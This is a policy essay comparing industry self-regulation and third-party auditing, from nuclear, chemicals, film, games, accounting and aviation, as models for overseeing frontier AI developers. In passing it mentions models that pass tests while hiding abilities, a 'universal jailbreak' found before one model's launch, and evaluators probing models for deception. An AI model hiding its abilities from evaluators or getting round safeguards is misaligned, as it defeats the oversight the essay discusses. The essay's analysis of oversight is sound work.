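A company gives up some control when it lets an overseer stop a product or publish without permission, or makes the overseer secure enough to withstand retaliation from the company. A company can also show whether it wants binding oversight by how it responds to proposals to give the overseer's decisions the force of law.

| | Meta's Oversight Board | Tobacco research committee | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
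|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop a release? | It can reverse a decision on a post, but not block a new policy or product | No | Undecided |
| Can it publish without consent? | Yes, though Meta controls much of the information | Scientists could publish results from ordinary grants; lawyers controlled the special projects | Unknown |
| Can it survive the company's displeasure? | Until the money runs out, currently after 2028 | No; the companies could stop paying | Unknown; members could probably leave |
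| Do its founders oppose giving it legal force? | Nobody has seriously proposed it in the US | Not proposed for the committee, but the companies long fought government regulation | They first asked for federal oversight |

Anyone could have applied most of these tests to the tobacco committee in January 1954, decades before the documents came out. The "Frank Statement" promised research and advice but gave nobody the power to change or withdraw a cigarette, whatever the research found. A reader with no way of knowing that the companies were insincere could still have seen that the committee would not protect smokers if they were.

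The Oversight Board does much better, because it publishes criticism that Meta would surely prefer to avoid and Meta cannot sack a member for writing it. But it lacks the powers that matter most for frontier AI. A similar board for an AI developer could order the company to correct one of a chatbot's answers, but could only advise it on releasing the next model. The board would also normally have 90 days to decide a case, or 30 in an emergency, but the developer in the biological-weapons example has only three weeks.

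The test about legal force is the most revealing of the four, but it can mislead. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, while several of its rivals opposed it. Critics pointed out that restrictions on new products and advertising would help protect Philip Morris, which already sold the most cigarettes. A company can also support a law that gives an overseer official status but little power. Under OpenAI's plan of June 2026, for example, a government office would have tested models but could not have blocked a launch. It therefore helps to ask whether a company would let a public authority enforce the overseer's decision against it.

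The evidence on the Standards Authority is incomplete because its founders have published no charter. Stan reported in September that they had not set out its enforcement powers. Their earlier request for federal oversight suggests that they want more than the appearance of restraint. Zuckerberg's reported opposition to that version of the plan suggests the same, because he would have had little reason to fight a body he expected to be harmless. But the request does not show how much power the founders would have accepted.

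If the founders leave out a power to stop releases, the omission will be ambiguous evidence, because an agreement among competitors to keep models off the market could break antitrust law. Antitrust law does not stop them from meeting the other tests. They could pay several years of the Authority's costs in advance into a trust they cannot reclaim, as Meta did for the Oversight Board. They could give the Authority the right to publish a failed test result without the developer's permission, except for details that would help an attacker. And they could ask Congress now to let a public agency enforce the Authority's findings. Nick Clegg, who helped to set up the Oversight Board as a Meta executive, was among those arguing in September 2026 against leaving AI companies to police themselves.

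## When self-policing has worked in other industries, and when it has failed

Other industries have policed themselves for decades, with very different results. American nuclear operators set up a strict private inspection body, while chemical companies mostly trusted each other to report their own progress. Film studios and video game publishers created bodies that judged their products before release.

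### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Until then each utility had mostly kept to itself. Executives now saw that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk. Rees interviewed more than a hundred people and judged INPO a surprising success.

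After the 2010 disaster, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for oil companies and described how it worked. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took a week or two to write and review their report. INPO matched industry salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

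INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the utilities' chief executives privately and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost utilities money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and charges less for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this. Because the utilities own the insurer together, each also helps pay for the others' accidents.

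INPO needed several years to gain this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to CSIS, and the industry responded by giving it more power. Its reputation dates mostly from its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported serious problems from 1984, including staff asleep on the job. INPO kept pressing the plant's owner, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a restart plan, an industry panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

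The public sees very little of INPO's inspections. INPO shares a plant's results with its managers and the chief executives, tells the NRC about serious problems, and removes the plant's name before passing lessons on to others. Secrecy probably helps workers speak frankly, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned the rigour of some inspections and asked whether industry funding compromises them.

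In March 2002, corrosion was found in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant put off an inspection, and the agency's own task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to learn enough from experience elsewhere. INPO's confidential report on the case became public only because somebody leaked it (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

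Still, plants improved a great deal in INPO's first three decades. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. In 2007, the median output was above 91% and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate both fell by a factor of seven.

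INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for the improvement. The NRC was also regulating the plants throughout this period, and utilities had a financial reason to improve because reliable plants earn more money. Every operator belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. But what happened at Peach Bottom, where a utility's peers helped to remove its management, is hard to explain without INPO.

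The nuclear industry's self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had a public regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because it could close a plant whose owner ignored INPO. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that, together with earlier cuts and proposed cuts to security inspections, reduce its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency says the plants' better record justifies this. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency ...*, reported for CNN that the cuts made more self-policing possible. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) schedules a review of the agency's agreement with INPO only after an assessment due in December 2028. If INPO has been strict mainly because the NRC was watching,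 its standards may slip over the next few years.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in the United States were already losing public support, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. Only people living near the plants distinguished one company from another. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1989.

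Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide the amount. A company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but by 2000 it had never done so for breaking the codes.

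King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and classified it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted or clean if it emitted less.

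Chemical firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.4 in firms' yearly changes. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left. In a separate comparison of total emissions, the yearly rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. The industry roughly halved its toxic emissions over the decade, so its trade association could point to real progress, though the programme may have done little to cause it.

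The firms that joined Responsible Care may simply have been those that found pollution hardest to reduce. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using circumstances at a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead a company to join, but would not directly change how much its plant in Louisiana polluted. Using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001, the paper found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

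The exact size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft covering fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members did no better than non-members in pollution per worker, and 7% to 9% worse on some measures. Neither version found that Responsible Care made the average plant cleaner. A company could use membership to reassure critics and then put less effort into cutting pollution.

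The programme seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. One explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, whereas air pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the cost of accidents to the industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. If the same holds for AI, an industry body would do more to prevent theft of its members' models than to stop customers from using them to harm other people.

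After the first critical studies, the association strengthened Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members also needed outside certification of their management systems. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

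Certification made it harder for a company to claim procedures it did not have. But certifiers of a management system check whether the company plans, measures and reviews its pollution, and a company can do all of that and still pollute heavily. The two pollution studies use data from before certification, so they cannot show whether it worked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a "substantial academic debate" over whether voluntary pollution programmes work.

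### Film censorship and video game ratings

Hollywood began to censor itself because governments were already censoring films. In 1915 the Supreme Court refused to treat films as protected speech, and several states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban them. The studios' trade association adopted its own Production Code in 1930, but producers largely ignored it until 1934, when Catholic leaders organised a boycott. The association then set up an office under Joseph Breen to vet scripts and finished films. A member that released a film without Breen's certificate faced a $25,000 fine. The largest studios also owned many of the best cinemas, so few good cinemas would show an uncertified film.

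For about two decades the major studios released almost nothing without a certificate. This limited what film-makers could express and what viewers could see. The Code prohibited homosexual themes, romance between black and white characters, ridicule of the clergy, and attractive portrayals of crime. In the play *The Children's Hour*, a pupil accuses two women teachers of being lovers, but in the 1936 film version, *These Three*, she accuses one teacher of an affair with the other's fiancé. Breen was unelected, and a writer who disagreed with him could not easily take the film to another large studio.

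Hollywood's Production Code lost influence as the forces supporting it weakened. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios' control of cinemas, and in 1952 it gave films constitutional protection. Distributors began to release successful films without a certificate, and in 1968 the Motion Picture Association of America replaced the Code with age ratings.

Video game publishers chose ratings from the start. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal ratings body if the industry did not act. Publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) the next year. It rates each game from material that the publisher submits, and it can fine a publisher that hides content. Its power comes mainly from console makers, which require a rating, and from large shops, most of which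 will not stock a game without one.

After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the FTC began to check whether shops followed video game age ratings. It sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to buy games rated M, for people aged 17 and over.

| Year of survey | Teenagers who managed to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

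The 2000 figure comes from Techdirt's *If Your Kid's Playing M-Rated Games, You Can't Blame The Retailer* (2013), but the Entertainment Merchants Association, which represents shops, gives 84%. The improvement began with the big chains. The FTC found that in 2006 teenagers could buy M-rated games at 35% of national sellers and 63% of regional and local ones. The ESRB works with a council of retailers and sends its own undercover shoppers to stores twice a year.

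Other entertainment industries faced the same undercover shoppers and did worse. The FTC reported that in 2012, 24% of the teenage shoppers bought a ticket to an R-rated film, 30% bought an R-rated DVD, and 47% bought a music CD with an explicit-content warning. Regular public measurement does not guarantee the same result everywhere, but sales to teenagers fell in all four categories.

These surveys measured whether shops followed the ratings, not whether the ratings were right. In 2005 players unlocked a sex scene that the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had disabled but left in the game's code. The ESRB had rated the game without seeing the scene and had to change the rating to adults only. An AI evaluator has a similar problem when a model behaves well in tests but has abilities that the developer did not disclose or does not know about.

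The legal threat behind the ESRB turned out to be weak. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. Shops were just as strict as before in the FTC's survey a year later, perhaps because refusing these sales had become routine and the big chains did not want to look irresponsible.

### When companies keep their promises

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when self-policing works and when it fails in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Some of these facilities had promised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they would look for, report and correct their own violations in return for lower penalties.

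Facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to do so when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had often broken the rules before. These findings suggest that promises may not reform the worst companies, and that steady inspection works better than pressure to make a promise. A developer that signed the White House accord mainly to stay on good terms with the president resembles the facilities that promised under threat.

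Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) explains how a regulator can combine trust with force. It arranges the regulator's responses in a pyramid, with the mildest at the bottom because they should be used far more often. The regulator starts with persuasion. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to fines, then to criminal charges, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Most companies never face the harsher penalties, but they cooperate early because they know the regulator can impose them.

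In the example of the developer three weeks from launch, an agency might first ask for better safeguards, then issue a formal warning, then fine the company, and suspend the model only if all that failed. In 2026 the US government mostly had only the mildest and most severe kinds of response. It relied on voluntary promises, but in June it also imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models. There was little in between except state laws with fines of about $1 million. Developers know that a government with few options between requesting changes and shutting down a major product will often let moderate faults pass.

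The oil spill commission gives two examples of self-regulation with too little government oversight. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, and the SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities that had opposed rules on toxic coal ash also offered a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA stepped back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

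### How far AI developers resemble these industries

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care before certification) | Film (Production Code) | Video games (ESRB) | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities | About 160 members among 1,500 firms | A few large studios | Many publishers, but few console makers and large retailers | Perhaps a dozen |
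| Shared fate | Very strong | Strong for reputation, weak otherwise | Strong when censors or boycotts threatened | Moderate | Partial, because rivals can gain from one firm's failure |
| Penalties | Peer pressure, insurance costs, possible shutdown | Almost none | Fines and loss of cinemas | Fines and loss of shops and consoles | None yet from an industry body |
| Outside threat | A regulator that can close a plant | General fear of stricter laws | State censors and boycotts | A federal ratings body | EU enforcement, bills in Congress, presidential action |
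| Visibility of failure | Shutdowns are easy to count, but grades are secret | Emissions data are public | Anyone can watch the film | Undercover shoppers can test shops cheaply | Partly visible after release, mostly hidden before it |
| Result | Much safer plants, though INPO was one cause among several | No gain on pollution, fewer accidents | Near-total compliance at a high cost in expression | Sales to teenagers fell from 85% to 13% of attempts | Too early to know |

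AI developers are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, which favours self-regulation. Reicin, in *Industry Self-Regulation*, cites research suggesting that self-regulation works best among a small number of similar companies that depend on one another, especially if the government might step in. Reicin runs an organisation that operates self-regulation programmes, but the records of the nuclear and chemical industries support the same conclusion. AI developers are less alike than nuclear utilities, though, because only some of them release open-weight models.

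AI developers also share less of a common fate than nuclear utilities did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives each developer some interest in the others' safety. But nuclear utilities hardly competed when they founded INPO. A household in Philadelphia could not switch to a safer utility's electricity, so other utilities did not risk losing customers by lending Peach Bottom their best engineers. A company unhappy with OpenAI can move to Anthropic within days. Even City Journal, which favours self-regulation, sees the need to collaborate as the biggest obstacle, because AI companies are "wired for competition".

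Insurance would put less pressure on AI developers than it does on nuclear utilities. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, and he doubts that having to hold that much cash in reserve would change how Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaves. A reactor accident also destroys an expensive asset that the utility owns, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon leaves the developer's computers intact. Trout still sees considerable potential in compulsory insurance against catastrophes, partly because insurers could correct the overconfidence of a young industry.

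Cloud companies could refuse to host models that had failed an industry body's tests, and banks could refuse to buy them, as cinemas, shops and console makers have refused films and games without an industry seal or rating. That would hurt a developer more than losing a certificate that nobody asks for. But Google runs one of the largest clouds and also develops frontier models, much as film studios once owned cinemas. Courts would closely examine any agreement among such companies to shut out a rival.

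The outside threat is weaker for AI in the United States than it was for nuclear power. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and none of the serious bills has passed. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which may matter more to a global company than anything an industry body could do. The threat of legislation can be enough to create an industry body, as it was with the ESRB. But shops took about a decade to enforce the ESRB's ratings strictly, and a federal agency kept publishing their poor results during that time.

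AI also changes faster than nuclear power. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the oil spill commission that his industry kept moving to new places and adopting new technologies. INPO inspected fixed sites that used a few known designs. AI developers are more like the oil companies Tillerson described, and they too have trade secrets that they would not want a rival's engineer to see on a two-week visit.

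AI developers could easily copy one feature of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-policing body: it does not lobby for nuclear power. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, belonged to a trade association that had started out by protecting its members from regulation. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the American Petroleum Institute was unfit to police drilling because it lobbied for the oil industry, though the industry later set up its safety centre there. The founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could keep it separate from their lobbying from the beginning.

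The most important difference between the successes and the failures may be whether outsiders can see when a company falls short. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant publish its emissions. No comparable record exists for AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and rates self-regulation without an independent certifier the weakest. Several of the methods it considers need a trusted outsider to vouch for the result. The paper adds that an industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better.

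Outsiders can test models already on sale much as the FTC uses undercover shoppers. A tester with an ordinary account can ask each company's model for help with a list of dangerous tasks, count how often it complies, and publish the results every year. This would be cheap, and no company could prevent it without also shutting out customers, but it would not cover models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. To inspect those, an industry body would need the kind of access INPO has, and the public would need a better way than leaks to learn what the inspectors saw.

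An industry body strong enough to make AI developers obey its rules could also repeat the Production Code's mistake. If the leading companies agreed on which subjects their chatbots would refuse to discuss, a novelist or historian refused by one chatbot would be refused by the others too. The body could limit this danger by making binding rules only about severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and letting each company decide what else its models may say.

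## Whether an inspector can be independent of the company it checks

Company policies, the September accord, the planned Standards Authority, licensed private regulators and some bills in Congress all rely on outsiders to check what AI developers have done. In most of these arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it costs the auditor $2 million on average. This can influence even an honest auditor, because people who depend on a client can come to see doubtful cases the client's way.

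### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to remove this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. The auditor visits three times a year and measures the pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke.

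Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anybody checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

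The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
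4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

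The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if an audit was honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly over. Accurate audits of AI developers may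 similarly change little unless somebody acts on them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a well-paid auditor can still invent readings if nobody repeats them, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their auditors.

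The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. Pollution readings are also easier to check than AI models, because a second engineer can repeat a measurement with the same equipment, while evaluators of AI models often disagree about what to measure.

### Accountants who reviewed one another

From the late 1970s, the large American accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years, under a programme run by their professional association. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. The profession funded the Public Oversight Board that supervised the programme. In 2000, when the Board planned to investigate whether the firms had broken independence rules, the association's section for these firms said it would not pay for the work.

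In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts in off-the-books partnerships. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. About a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, conducted by its rival Deloitte. The firms competed for clients, but each knew that another large firm would soon review its own work.

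Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers fund it. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common the problem is. Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the earlier programme, which no major firm ever failed.

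The Act also let a committee of the company's independent directors, instead of its managers, choose the auditor, and banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. But the company still pays its auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress declined.

Public inspection of auditors seems to help. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments refused it access. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, though the countries may also have differed in other ways.

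A public inspector can also lose its independence. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, which let KPMG improve the files before the inspections. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

More recently, the PCAOB has been loosening its own rules. In June 2026, it proposed to stop requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By September, it had voted to ease the standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). In August, Cohn (2026) reported better inspection results at the six largest firms (*PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Investors cannot easily tell whether such improvements come from better audits or more lenient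 inspections.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. The law therefore lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role. Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions, while an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

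The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA set up an international panel with NASA and nine foreign regulators. In October 2019, the panel concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who were checking its work for the FAA.

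In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee gave examples of how this arrangement had failed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". At least four of the authorised employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, so the FAA would not have fully solved the problem by employing the inspectors itself.

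Congress kept the system but changed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers face penalties for interfering with these employees' work, and must tell the FAA about systems that could take control from the pilot. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before it delegates the checks.

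In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still influence the authorised employees' pay and their chances of being laid off. An AI regulator would be tempted to use a developer's staff in the same way, because nobody else knows the model as well. If it did, it would need to protect those employees' pay and careers from managers whose launches they might delay.

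### AI auditing in late 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people audit frontier AI full-time. In January 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do unaided, had about 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which mostly tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government.

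Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing. Many of the other contributors work for groups that would get more business if audits became compulsory. But they are critical of their own field, saying that outside evaluators put in only a fraction of the effort that the companies' best internal teams do.

Most evaluators send questions to a model and study its answers, which tells them little about how the company trained it or protects it. Developers that let them test an unreleased model usually give them a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. A developer may change the model halfway through testing and make the earlier results useless. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of included the model's written reasoning, versions trained not to refuse dangerous requests, some internal documents, and one staff interview.

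Inspectors' access to AI models improved during 2026. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, reports in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that METR had access for a month in the spring to unreleased models at four laboratories. Britain's institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and published its discovery of a "universal jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards on many subjects. But Gadinis argues that nobody independent checks whether companies follow their own safety procedures.

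Charities and AI companies provide most of the money for private evaluators, while taxpayers fund the government institutes. Contracts between developers and evaluators are usually confidential and often restrict what the evaluator may publish. Even without such a clause, an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. In a more promising case, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted safety document, and METR could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

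| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Hardly anybody |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings |
| US accounting since 2002 | The company's independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |
| Boeing since the 2020 reform | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | The FAA |
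| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Usually the developer | Charities, developers or governments | No established body |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice. They want the leading developers to reach the second soon, at which auditors would see more private information and examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and in January the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The auditors hired under the September accord will therefore have to trust some of what the companies tell them.

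The law has begun to require outside checks. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must have their riskiest models evaluated externally unless they cannot find qualified evaluators, so the shortage of auditors can excuse a company from the requirement.

California's SB 813, the bill on independent verification organisations that Thomas criticised in April, became law on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. Registration can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer that chooses its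 own auditor can still look for the most lenient one on the register.

A newer bill, AB 1, goes further by having the state assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control came from the companies' voluntary reports. Under the bill, as in the Gujarat experiment, companies would not choose their own inspectors.

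### Remedies that work with few experts

Drawing auditors by lot is difficult when there are so few of them. A random draw might send Apollo's specialists in AI deception to judge whether a model can help make a biological weapon. But the important part of the Gujarat rule was that the plant did not choose its own auditor. A public body could pick the best-qualified team for each developer and rule out anyone with a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as they surely would at a frontier developer.

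Conflicts of interest will be common because the same small group of people moves between companies, evaluators and governments. Of the experts who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie report about California's law, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A waiting period of several years would exclude too many of the few qualified people, but a shorter ban on auditing a former employer would be manageable.

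Pooled fees are easier to introduce because they do not require more experts. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, more than the annual budget of Britain's institute. Someone other than the developers would have to control the money. The tobacco companies also pooled their research funds, but the research committee was still not independent of them. Brundage and colleagues want to explore payment by insurers or regulators, but they do not yet recommend any one model because there is so little evidence.

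Mandatory rotation of auditors looks less useful. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could audit the same plant, and false reports were still common. Rotation would also force an AI evaluator to leave a developer just as it had learned how the company's systems worked.

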